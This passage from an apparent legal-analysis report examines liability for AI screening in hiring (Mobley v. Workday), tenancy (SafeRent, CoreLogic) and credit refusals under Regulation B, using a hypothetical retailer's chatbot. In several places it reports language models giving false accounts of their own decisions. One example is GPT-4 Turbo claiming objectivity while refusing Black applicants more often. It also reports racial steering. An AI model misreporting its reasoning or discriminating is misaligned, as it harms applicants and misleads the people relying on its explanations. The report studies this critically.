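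On March 6 Lin rejected both arguments (HR Dive, 2026). She held that the earlier decision had not depended on deference and that a court may still find an agency's long-held view persuasive. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on". That fairly describes what changed, but a win for Workday would have ended the collective. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026), so an appeals court may not consider the question for some time.

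### Bias tests and customer data

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected what went into the tests, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. She did not think Workday had waived the privilege by mentioning in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, the defence lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood conclude that their clients should have lawyers direct the testing.

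If other courts agree, a provider can tell customers that it tests its model for bias and withhold the results from applicants. Outsiders can audit a general chatbot, but only with their own prompts, and a rejected applicant needs to know how the chatbot responded to the employer's prompts.

Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' data on applicants. Workday's contracts allow it to release the data under a court order but give it no right to obtain the data on demand, so she held that Workday did not control it. Some of the customers that Mobley's lawyers subpoenaed had answered that he should ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together.

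Beeler did side with Mobley on one point, ordering Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government. Workday uses its own AI tools to hire, and Beeler found that the reports bear on whether it knew of possible disparities.

### California law

The plaintiffs, some of whom live outside California, had meanwhile added claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin first dismissed these claims for lack of a connection to California. She let them proceed on June 22, 2026, after the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, maintains and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing before that ruling, she called Workday's objection "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states.

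Workday also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, to hold that an agent is directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that this could matter to companies that build hiring tools in California even when the applicants live and apply elsewhere.

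The June ruling also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint didn't explain how software could discriminate against someone with her conditions. The new complaint alleged that hiring algorithms can pick up proxies for disability, such as medical leave or a work history that fits a period of treatment and recovery. Lin found this enough for the claim to continue. The furniture retailer's chatbot could similarly mark down a warehouse applicant for a year missing from his résumé, and the office manager would see only the low score.

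In the same ruling, Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. She also struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring. The plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

A California rule in force since October 2025 closely resembles Lin's 2024 decision. It treats anyone who performs one of an employer's traditional functions on its behalf as the employer's agent, even if an automated decision system does some or all of the work. The regulations' definition of such a system includes software that only helps a person decide, so a chatbot that scores applicants would probably qualify. The regulations also require employers to keep the system's data for four years. This may be the most useful part for the woman who suspects that the retailer's chatbot marks down career gaps, because a retailer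 in California could have to keep the chat history she needs.

But the definition doesn't settle whether the chatbot's provider is an agent. The provider still has to be acting on the employer's behalf.

### Workday's defence

By September 2026 the plaintiffs had asked Lin to certify classes, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340 Dayton, 2026). On November 10 Workday opposed this and also asked her to break up the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in the filings, as quoted in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

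Part of Workday's defence is that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could only decide job by job whether the employer had delegated anything. Each customer also decides whether to turn on the three features at issue and how to configure them, and two different companies built those features using different data.

Workday says that for most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is less damaging to the plaintiffs than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. A difference in rejection rates between older and younger applicants would be better evidence, but nobody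 has shown one. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

The gap in the evidence is serious, and a party that can't prove its case should lose. But the applicants haven't been able to get the customers' data or the bias tests, so we can infer little from the gap about whether the software is fair.

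Workday has also told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify protected traits such as race, age or disability. This would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but not to a claim of disparate impact, which concerns the effects of a neutral practice, or to the claim about medical leave, which depends on the software using something that isn't itself a protected trait.

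### Chang's test of decisional weight

In *Algorithm as Agent* (September 2026), the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang proposes a general rule for when a supplier becomes an agent. Chang argues that liability should follow "decisional weight", or how far the supplier's output determines the applicant's outcome. Under this rule, a supplier whose software rejects people before any human sees them would be an agent, but one that supplies a searchable database without scores would not.

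Recommendations are the difficult case. Chang would not call the supplier an agent if recruiters treat its score as one consideration among several. But if recruiters can overrule the score and almost never do, it carries as much weight as an automatic rejection, and the supplier is an agent. In the hiring experiment, people's choices followed a three-to-one bias almost exactly, which suggests that recruiters who rarely overrule the score could be common.

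Chang wrote partly to defend the agent theory against changes in federal policy. On January 27, 2025, the EEOC removed from its website its 2023 guidance explaining that Title VII's disparate-impact rules apply to hiring algorithms. Executive Order 14281 followed in April. Chang argues that neither change affects the agent theory, because the theory rests on the text of Title VII. Congress did not define "agent", and courts give undefined common-law terms their common-law meaning.

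This seems right about agents, since Lin's 2024 ruling relied on the statutes and earlier cases rather than on the EEOC. The age claim is a little more vulnerable, because in March 2026 Lin gave some weight to the EEOC's long-standing view that the age statute protects applicants. The claim would lose that support if the commission changed its position.

At common law, an agent must be subject to the principal's control. An employer can't inspect or direct Workday's scoring rules, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor than an agent. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. An employer can switch features off, change their settings, audit the results, overrule a score or cancel the contract. He finds the same idea in Lin's ruling and calls it "functional control inversion".

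The reply has some support in the American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, under which someone can be an agent even if the principal has no say over their professional judgement. But a customer can cancel almost any contract and ignore almost any advice. If that amounts to control, the control requirement excludes very few suppliers, and whether a supplier is an agent depends almost entirely on decisional weight.

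Chang's test is also narrower than Lin's. Lin wrote in the 2025 order that whether the software has a disparate impact is a common question, regardless of how much weight each employer gives its recommendations. An applicant can belong to the collective because Workday passed a low score to an employer, even if the employer ignored it. Lin was deciding only who could sue together, so the two positions may be compatible. The difference matters because a test that depends on how each recruiter behaves supports Workday's argument, in its latest filings, that a court must consider each job separately.

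Chang describes Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters and sees confirmation in their agreement. They weren't very independent, because California completed its definition after Lin's ruling and Mobley's lawyers had good reason to repeat the words of a judge who had agreed with them.

### Open models and Walters v. OpenAI

Two of Chang's examples concern general-purpose AI directly. The first is a model that its developer publishes for anyone to download. If an employer runs the model on its own computers, Chang says, the employer has delegated nothing to the developer, and only the employer is liable. This is sensible, since the developer may not know that the employer exists. But whether a rejected applicant can sue a second company may then depend on where the model was running, which the applicant has no way of knowing.

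The second is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case over ChatGPT's false statements about the radio host Mark Walters. The journalist who had prompted ChatGPT recognised within about an hour and a half that its answer was false. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. On Chang's reading, the journalist remained the decision-maker because he chose the prompt and judged the output, whereas the employers in *Mobley* had allegedly handed the screening decision to Workday.

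*Walters* shows how Chang's test would work on a chatbot, but it is not authority for the test. The Georgia court was applying defamation law and did not decide who counts as an agent in hiring.

### The retailer's chatbot

Like the journalist, the furniture retailer's office manager chose the prompt, but unlike him, she did not judge the output when she rejected everyone who scored below six without opening their files. For each way she might use the chatbot, the table applies the two tests only to the software's part in the decision.

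| What the manager does | Lin: does the software take part in deciding? | Chang: does its output carry the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks who has a forklift licence, which the job requires | No, it applies her filter | No |
| Sets criteria and weights, asks for a ranking, then checks it against the files | Arguable, since the model still judges how well each person meets them | Probably not |
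| Asks which of two applicants is stronger, then reads both files and decides | Probably | Probably not |
| Asks for scores and rejects everyone below six unread | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the chatbot does what Mobley alleges Workday's software does. Unlike a spreadsheet, it can decide that three short jobs are worse than one long one. If liability depended only on whether the software took part in the decision, the provider could well be liable.

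But an agent also has to act on the employer's behalf, and a chatbot provider differs from Workday in this respect. An employer that signs up for recruiting software and uploads its vacancies has clearly asked Workday to help it hire, and Workday has agreed. The retailer bought a chatbot subscription to write product descriptions. A lawyer for the applicants could argue that each prompt was a request and each answer a service performed for the retailer. This argument has some force, because under the common law performing the service can be enough to show consent. But it would make OpenAI the agent of any business that asked ChatGPT to do something the business used to do itself.

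Chang's test would also make the provider's liability depend on something it can't see. OpenAI would be an agent only if the office manager didn't read the files. Workday can at least tell which customers have switched on its scoring features, and it designed those features for hiring. It can test them for that purpose and charge for the risk.

No court has ruled on whether the provider of a general chatbot acts as an employer's agent when the employer uses it to screen applicants. If the employer drifted into that use, a judge would most likely treat the provider as a supplier of tools. Comparing the chatbot to a spreadsheet would misdescribe the technology, but the provider never took on the job of screening anyone. A provider that advertised an assistant for ranking applicants would be much closer to Workday, whose website promised to move candidates through the process automatically.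 So would a company that builds a recruiting product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name.

The retailer is liable in any of these cases. Its 60 staff put it above the minimums of 15 employees for Title VII and 20 for the age statute. If the woman with the career gap loses the provider as a defendant, she also loses the chance to combine her evidence with that of applicants to other businesses that used the same chatbot.

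### The burden on software suppliers

The main practical objection to agent liability is that it would cripple companies that sell software by subscription. A supplier with thousands of customers would face claims over hiring decisions it didn't make, for jobs it knew nothing about. Workday has warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs.

Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced this kind of liability for decades, and that his test excludes suppliers of mere tools. He also expects contracts to resolve much of the problem. Workday already negotiates with its customers over who will bear legal costs, and they could divide the risk of discrimination claims the same way. Colorado's 2026 law has its own rule for allocating fault between supplier and customer.

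These replies are persuasive for Workday but weaker for a chatbot provider, which, unlike a staffing agency, may not know that it is helping anyone to hire. A retailer with one ordinary subscription would also have little chance of negotiating terms. If courts treated the provider as an agent, it could write a clause passing the cost of liability back to its customers, and the furniture retailer would probably accept it without reading it.

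## SafeRent and CoreLogic: tenant scores under housing law

AI regulation has focused less on renting than on hiring, and the EU AI Act leaves private tenancies off its list of high-risk uses. But US courts have already dealt with two suits over tenant-screening software, both against SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The company agreed to pay $2.275 million to settle a Massachusetts suit over a tenant score, and won a Connecticut suit over a criminal-record filter.

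The main federal statute is the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or having children. It does not list poverty or the use of public assistance to pay rent.

### The voucher holders' suit against SafeRent

In spring 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman, was hoping to move into an apartment in Massachusetts. Fortune (2024) reports that she got an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service included SafeRent's algorithm for scoring rental applicants. Louis had a housing voucher, a subsidy that a public housing authority pays directly to the landlord. Vouchers cover over 73% of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the renters. The firm says SafeRent's score ignored vouchers and landlords could not adjust it.

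A tenant who earns $1,800 a month would spend 83% of her income on a rent of $1,500. If a voucher pays 73% of the rent, she owes $405, less than a quarter of her income. A score that leaves out the voucher greatly overstates the risk of renting to her.

The renters sued SafeRent and a property manager, claiming that the score harmed voucher holders, whom Massachusetts law protects, and Black and Hispanic voucher holders in particular. In July 2023 the federal trial court in Massachusetts let claims against SafeRent proceed. The federal housing department's guidance on tenant screening (HUD, 2024) cites two rulings, this one and an early one in the CoreLogic case, as holding that a screening company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act.

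The case settled without a trial, and SafeRent admitted no fault. Judge Angel Kelley gave the settlement final approval on November 20, 2024. The *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts limits the classes to voucher holders whom landlords in the state had refused since May 2021 because of their SafeRent score.

The limits on scoring may matter more than the money. For five years, SafeRent must omit from its reports both its score and any accept-or-decline recommendation based on a tenant-screening score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. Together, these terms let SafeRent score other renters but not voucher holders. They bind only SafeRent, so a landlord could still paste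 a voucher holder's application into a chatbot and ask for a score.

### The Arroyos' suit against CoreLogic

Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. In April 2016 the building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-record filter. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential rejected him. The on-site staff could not see what the record was. In December Arroyo learned it was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which she then got dismissed.

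CoreLogic's CrimSAFE searches applicants' criminal records. The landlord chooses which kinds of offence to look for, how serious they must be and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that refusals based on CrimSAFE reports had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

In July 2023, after a ten-day trial, the federal court in Connecticut ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord made the decision. The SafeRent ruling came six days later. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the Connecticut court's reasoning but kept the result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or national origin, and the judges held that this wording does not exclude any class of defendant. A screening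 company can therefore be liable, but only if it caused the refusal.

It was foreseeable that a landlord with a criminal-record filter would refuse people with criminal records, but foreseeability was not enough. The court required a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the harm, meaning that the harm had to come at the first step after the conduct. WinnResidential's choices came between the two, since it had picked the settings, decided which employees could see the records and turned Mikhail down.

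Arroyo also compared WinnResidential to a company that fires someone on the word of a biased supervisor and can be liable for that supervisor's bias. The Second Circuit replied that the comparison holds only when the person deciding is a mere conduit for someone else, but the screening policy was WinnResidential's own.

WinnResidential had a lot of control but used little of it. When Arroyo complained to a state commission, WinnResidential answered that it didn't know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The report included an instruction for staff to verify that the record applied to the applicant, but the leasing agent didn't do so. The court was probably right not to blame CoreLogic for this, since CoreLogic gave every user the full records by default and WinnResidential chose to hide them from its staff. But under this ruling, a supplier can protect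 itself by giving landlords controls they seldom use.

### Whose standard the software applies

The different results in the two cases are fairly easy to reconcile. SafeRent, by the renters' account, decided what made a good tenant, while CoreLogic looked up what the landlord had asked for.

| | SafeRent's score | CrimSAFE | A chatbot asked for "the five best" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the criteria | SafeRent | The landlord | The model, unless the landlord lists them |
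| Whether the landlord can change them | No, according to the renters' lawyers | Yes, in the settings | Yes, in the prompt, but without knowing what else the model weighs |
| What the landlord gets | A score | Matching records, and a result based on the landlord's own criteria | A ranking, with reasons on request |
| Outcome in court | Claims allowed, then a settlement | No liability, for lack of direct causation | No known case |

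On the criterion in the table's first row, a chatbot is closer to SafeRent than to CoreLogic. If the furniture retailer's manager asks only for the five best applicants for a flat, the provider couldn't say, as CoreLogic did, that it only applied the landlord's policy.

The provider could still say that nothing it sold was connected with housing until the manager typed her request. Her choice to use a general assistant in this way adds a decision between the product and the refusal, which would probably be enough to clear the provider under the Second Circuit's first-step rule. The rule binds federal courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. HUD took a broader view in 2024, when it wrote that anyone who plays "a substantial role" in a housing decision can be liable, and that a score or even an implicit opinion is often enough influence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for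 the United States as Amicus Curiae* also supported Arroyo on appeal.

The retailer is in a worse position than either supplier. It refused the applicant itself, so it can't argue that someone else's decision came between its conduct and the harm. Agency law, the basis for reaching a supplier in Mobley, can also add to a landlord's liability. If a screening company acts as the landlord's agent, the landlord is liable for what the company does, even without knowing about it.

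### The three-step test

The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. HUD's regulation divides such a case into three steps, and the Second Circuit used them in February 2026:

1. The renter proves that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The landlord proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
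3. The renter can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Suppose one of the retailer's 12 flats falls vacant and 40 people apply. The manager uploads the applications, asks the chatbot for the five best and reads only those. A Black woman with a voucher is among the other 35.

To bring a claim based on discriminatory effect, she has to identify the practice that caused the disparity. In another part of the Arroyo case, about access to Mikhail's file, the Second Circuit held that one employee's failure to follow written policy is not itself a policy. It also quoted the Supreme Court's remark that a one-time decision "may not be a policy at all". The retailer's lawyer would say that the manager worded her request differently for every flat, so there were separate decisions and no practice.

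The practice seems best defined as the manager's use of the chatbot to shortlist applicants whenever a flat falls vacant, because that stays the same however she words the request. But this definition makes causation harder to prove, since one wording might disadvantage Black applicants and the next might not. The renter could instead challenge a single prompt, but she would then have results for only 40 people.

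Even a year of lettings may be too few. If five flats fall vacant, each attracts 20 White and 20 Black applicants, and the chatbot shortlists 17 White and 8 Black applicants in all, White applicants are about twice as likely to get through. But using the same calculation as for the warehouse jobs:

z = (0.17 − 0.08) / √(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.92

That is just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. Some federal appeals courts also require what the Supreme Court called "robust causality", meaning proof that the policy, and not some other difference between the applicants, produced the gap.

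The renter could also rely on the word "predictably." HUD said that national, state or local statistics can prove an effect. If the chat history shows that the model marked applicants down for having vouchers, she could combine it with figures on who holds vouchers in the area. Her expert could also run the manager's saved prompt a few hundred times, with and without the voucher, and count how often she makes the top five, a test that can't be done on a human landlord's judgment. The test only works if the provider still offers the same model. Both approaches also require the chats to have been kept, but California's four-year rule for keeping such data applies to employers, not landlords.

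If a manager saved one prompt and used it for every flat, the renter would have a clearer practice to challenge and a better chance at the second step.

**Justification.** Wanting tenants who pay the rent is a legitimate interest, but it is hard to show that the ranking serves it. HUD's regulation rules out hypothetical or speculative interests, and the department said in its 2024 guidance that only criteria well tailored to predict how someone will behave as a tenant can count as necessary. Validating a ranking requires comparing it with later outcomes, such as who fell behind on rent. The retailer has only 12 tenancies to compare, and it never learns how the people it refused would have paid.

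It might instead defend the result by pointing out that all five shortlisted applicants earned at least three times the rent. That could justify an income rule, but not the ranking if ten other applicants earned as much or if the model ignored a voucher. Asking the chatbot for its reasons afterwards wouldn't help much either, because the reasons it gives may leave out what changed the ranking, as in the résumé tests.

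Saving the manager's time is also a real interest, and probably her actual reason. It explains why she wanted a shortlist, but not why these five people should be on it. A court that applied HUD's wording strictly would probably reject the defence. A court that asked only whether the practice had "a legitimate rationale", a phrase from *Inclusive Communities*, might be more lenient, especially if the manager had written sensible criteria into the prompt.

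**A less discriminatory alternative.** If the case got this far, the renter could propose that the retailer publish a minimum income, count the voucher towards it, use the chatbot only to pull the figures from each application, and draw lots among those who qualify. This would take about as little time as asking the chatbot for the five best applicants. She would still need evidence that it produced a smaller disparity, and an income rule alone might not, because income also differs between racial groups. Counting the voucher is the change most likely to help her.

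### Tests of language models on housing

No published audit appears to have tested whether language models choose tenants fairly. We can learn little from Vohra and Ravikiran's null result about how models treat vouchers or eviction records, which seldom appear in a résumé.

Researchers have examined the advice that language models give home-seekers for racial steering, in which an agent guides customers towards different neighbourhoods according to their race. Fair-housing investigators test real-estate agents for steering with paired audits, and the same method works on a chatbot. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), a study of steering by language models, describes a 2024 audit that found racial steering by GPT-4. The model's default recommendations were closest to those it gave White home-seekers.

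This is a reason to test tenant selection, but it doesn't show what the test would find, because a model can recommend different districts to Black and White renters and still rank their applications equally. A useful audit would give models batches of 40 rental applications, ask for the best five, and vary the names and the source of the rent separately. Varying the source of the rent matters because the SafeRent complaint was about vouchers, and a model that ignored names could still rank voucher holders lower.

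### HUD's rule and guidance in late 2026

HUD first issued the three-step test as a rule in 2013. A court blocked a 2020 replacement before it took effect, and HUD formally restored the original test in 2023. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing the whole subpart that contains the test, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by December, so the test is still in the regulations.

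Repeal would not end disparate-impact claims because, as the lawyers de Kervor and Levine (2026) point out, HUD can't override *Inclusive Communities* by changing its regulations. But repeal would leave courts without a common text, and they already disagree. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has read the Supreme Court as demanding more of plaintiffs than HUD's rule does.

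It is less clear whether the 2024 tenant-screening guidance still stands. In September 2025 HUD told its staff to concentrate on cases with the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination and rescinded all guidance inconsistent with that instruction, according to *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates* (Beverly and Howard). The screening guidance discusses disparate impact at length, so it may well have been rescinded. But HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) doesn't include it among the eight documents listed, although it does include the guidance on housing advertisements that HUD issued the same day as the screening guidance. The screening guidance is also not among the 13 further withdrawals described in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026).

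A renter shouldn't expect HUD to act on it. It never bound judges, but her lawyer can still use its reasoning, which rests largely on court decisions.

A refused tenant can sue in federal or state court within two years of the refusal, without going through HUD. Finding help may be harder than it was, because the Second Circuit held that Arroyo's co-plaintiff, the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, had no right to sue. The court reasoned that an organisation can't create an injury for itself by spending money to investigate and oppose a company. Groups whose own services a landlord disrupts may still be able to sue. But a tenant usually sees only her own refusal, and fair housing groups are among the few outsiders who look for patterns.

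### What state law adds

State law can protect renters whom the federal Act leaves out, as Massachusetts law does for voucher holders. A renter there can complain that the chatbot marked her down for having a voucher, without proving anything about race. New Jersey finalised regulations in December 2025 that expressly apply disparate impact to housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 that federal and state civil-rights protections, including those for housing, remain enforceable.

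State agencies can also be quicker than courts. Arroyo filed a complaint against WinnResidential, the landlord, with Connecticut's human-rights commission, asking the company to accommodate Mikhail's disability. The commission held a hearing on June 13, 2017, and ten days later WinnResidential let him move in. Arroyo sued CoreLogic in federal court the following year. That case lasted nearly eight years, and she won nothing from it.

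That route is now in dispute as well. HUD certifies state and local agencies that enforce fair-housing laws, and in September 2025 it threatened to revoke the certification of agencies that don't meet new conditions. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued in March 2026, according to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's fair housing policy* (2026). They allege that the conditions bar agencies from pursuing disparate-impact claims even where state law expressly allows them, according to Mondaq's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement*. If HUD wins, an agency might have to give up its federal certification to pursue a claim like that of the woman with the voucher.

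## Refusing credit on a language model's advice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give reasons to the people they refuse, a duty most landlords don't have. The refusal itself triggers this duty, whatever method the lender used. A lender that got into the habit of asking a chatbot, without ever adopting it as a decision tool, owes the same explanation as one that bought a scoring system.

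Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, puts the duty to give notice on the creditor, meaning a business that regularly takes part in credit decisions. The furniture retailer is a creditor if it decides who may pay for a sofa in instalments. If it only forwards applications to a finance company, the finance company owes the notice. Regulation B exempts shops from this duty if they charge nothing for the credit, don't use a credit card account and allow no more than four instalments. In this example, the retailer charges interest over twelve months, so the exemption doesn't apply.

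The chatbot's provider would owe a notice only if it also regularly took part in credit decisions. A lawyer could use Mobley's argument against Workday to claim that it did, but the provider would then have to notify an applicant it didn't know about.

### What the notice must contain

The retailer has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the customer its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell her she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give all of this information orally, so a customer of a small shop may hear the reasons from a sales assistant.

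The lender must give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, those reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

| What the retailer writes | Does it meet the duty? |
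| --- | --- |
| "You did not meet our credit standards" | No, it isn't specific |
| "Our system gave you 4 out of 10" | No, a failing score is not a reason |
| "Length of employment", when that was the main reason | Yes |
| "Length of employment", when her debts were the main reason | No, it is specific but untrue |

Regulation B divides methods of evaluating applicants into statistically validated credit-scoring systems and judgmental systems, which are all the others. A general chatbot is a judgmental system even when it gives scores out of ten, because nobody derived those scores from the repayment records of past applicants. For a judgmental system, the reasons given for refusing credit must relate to the facts that the person making the decision actually reviewed. The drafters had in mind a loan officer with a file, and their wording is hard to apply if the retailer's manager reads only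 the chatbot's recommendation.

A lender that relies on a credit report to refuse credit must give a further notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. *Kistler v. Eightfold* raises the question of whether an AI-generated assessment is itself such a report. European Union law provides its own right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice interpreted in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

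### The 2022 and 2023 circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed algorithmic refusals in two circulars, which state how it reads the law. In 2022 it concluded that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against just ticking the nearest box on the bureau's sample form. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit because of the kinds of shops she used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

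Neither circular is safe to cite as the bureau's current view until a lawyer has checked the May 2025 notice in which the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Even if the circulars were withdrawn, the applicant would still be owed specific, principal reasons, because a circular can't create or remove a duty. That duty comes from the Act and section 1002.9 of Regulation B, and neither has an exception for complicated software.

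The National Consumer Law Center notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article for consumer lawyers, that the bureau left section 1002.9 unchanged when it amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the regulation's text and the legislation's purposes as requiring the stated reasons to accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. Their reading is close to what the bureau concluded in 2022, but it doesn't depend on the circular.

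### Why the chatbot's reason may not be the cause

If the office manager fills in the notice by asking the chatbot why it recommended a refusal, the reason it gives may not be the real one, because a language model has no record of its own decision to look up. It produces the explanation as it produced the recommendation, by predicting text that fits what came before, and "short time in current job" fits a refused application whether or not job tenure affected the refusal. Asking for the reasoning before the recommendation is somewhat better, because the written reasoning can then affect the recommendation. Other details can still affect the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning, as race and sex did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

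A model's general assurances that it is fair are unreliable. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It answered that it relied on objective criteria and did not consider personal characteristics. But it recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants.

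Sometimes the cause of a model's decision has nothing to do with the applicant. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann had Google's Gemma 3 answer mortgage applications with A for approval or B for denial. A version that Google had not yet trained to follow instructions approved everyone, whatever their credit score, probably because A was more common than B in its training text.

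Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved on a particular input, but they measure this in different ways. One is to delete the stated reason from the input and see how far the model's support for its answer falls. Another is to keep only the stated reason and see how much support remains.

These measures can conflict. Suppose a model refuses anyone with less than a year in their job and anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and an applicant fails both tests. If the applicant's short job tenure is deleted from the application, the model still refuses because of the debt payments, so by the deletion measure job tenure explains nothing. But the model also refuses if it is given only the job tenure, so by the other measure job tenure is a full explanation.

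Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third based on predicting how the model's output changes when the inputs change slightly, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They argue that the choice of measure should be guided by how people will use the explanation. They apply this argument to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal notices, and find that the legal setting supports some of the bank's choices and leaves others open. They studied methods that score or select a model's inputs, not a chatbot's own account of itself, but a lender checking a chatbot's account has to make similar choices.

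### Testing a stated reason

Suppose a customer wants to pay for a $2,400 sofa over twelve months. She has been in her job for five months, and her debt payments take 48% of her income. The store manager pastes her application into a chatbot, which recommends refusing credit because she hasn't been in her job long enough.

The manager can check this by changing one fact at a time and asking again. A model can give different answers to the same question, so she asks about each version 20 times, each time in a new conversation.

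| Version of the application | Time in job | Debt payments as a share of income | Refused | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 months | 48% | 20 | 0 |
| Longer in the job | 4 years | 48% | 18 | 2 |
| Less debt | 5 months | 30% | 3 | 17 |

If job tenure had been the main reason, four years in the job should have changed most of the answers. Only two changed, and that could be chance. If tenure made no difference, two approvals among these 40 runs would both fall in the same batch of 20 about half the time.

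Cutting the debt changed 17 answers, too many to plausibly be luck. In those 17 runs the customer still had only five months in her job, so short tenure was usually not enough for a refusal. The manager needs both changes because changing the tenure alone couldn't distinguish a model that ignores tenure from one that would have refused the customer on either ground.

The retailer could therefore truthfully write that the model recommended refusal mainly because debt payments were too high relative to income. The chatbot gave length of employment as the model's principal reason, but the retailer couldn't truthfully repeat that.

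With only 20 runs of each version, the true approval rate could be from about 62% to 97% after the debt cut, and as high as 32% with longer tenure. Tenure may explain the three refusals that remained after the debt fell, which the manager could check by running a version with both changes. She has tested only two facts, so the customer's name or street might matter too. She also chose how much to change each fact, and cutting the debt ratio to 44% instead might have changed nothing. The 60 runs show how the model tends to answer, but the customer got one answer, perhaps in a long conversation that already contained other people's applications.

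The reason for the refusal is harder to identify because the manager, not the chatbot, refused the customer. If she read "short job tenure" and refused because it convinced her, then tenure was her reason, even though the chatbot recommended refusal because of debt. If she would have accepted any recommendation, debt seems the better reason to give. Regulation B's commentary on judgmental systems suggests looking to what the manager reviewed, but its drafters did not anticipate an adviser whose stated reason differs from its real one. If the 30 days haven't run out, she should read the application and decide again.

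Few retailers will run 60 tests for the sale of one sofa. It would be simpler to write down a rule, such as a maximum debt ratio of 40%, and use the chatbot only to pull the figures from the application. The retailer would then know why it refused an applicant, because it had set the rule itself, and anyone could check the figures.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

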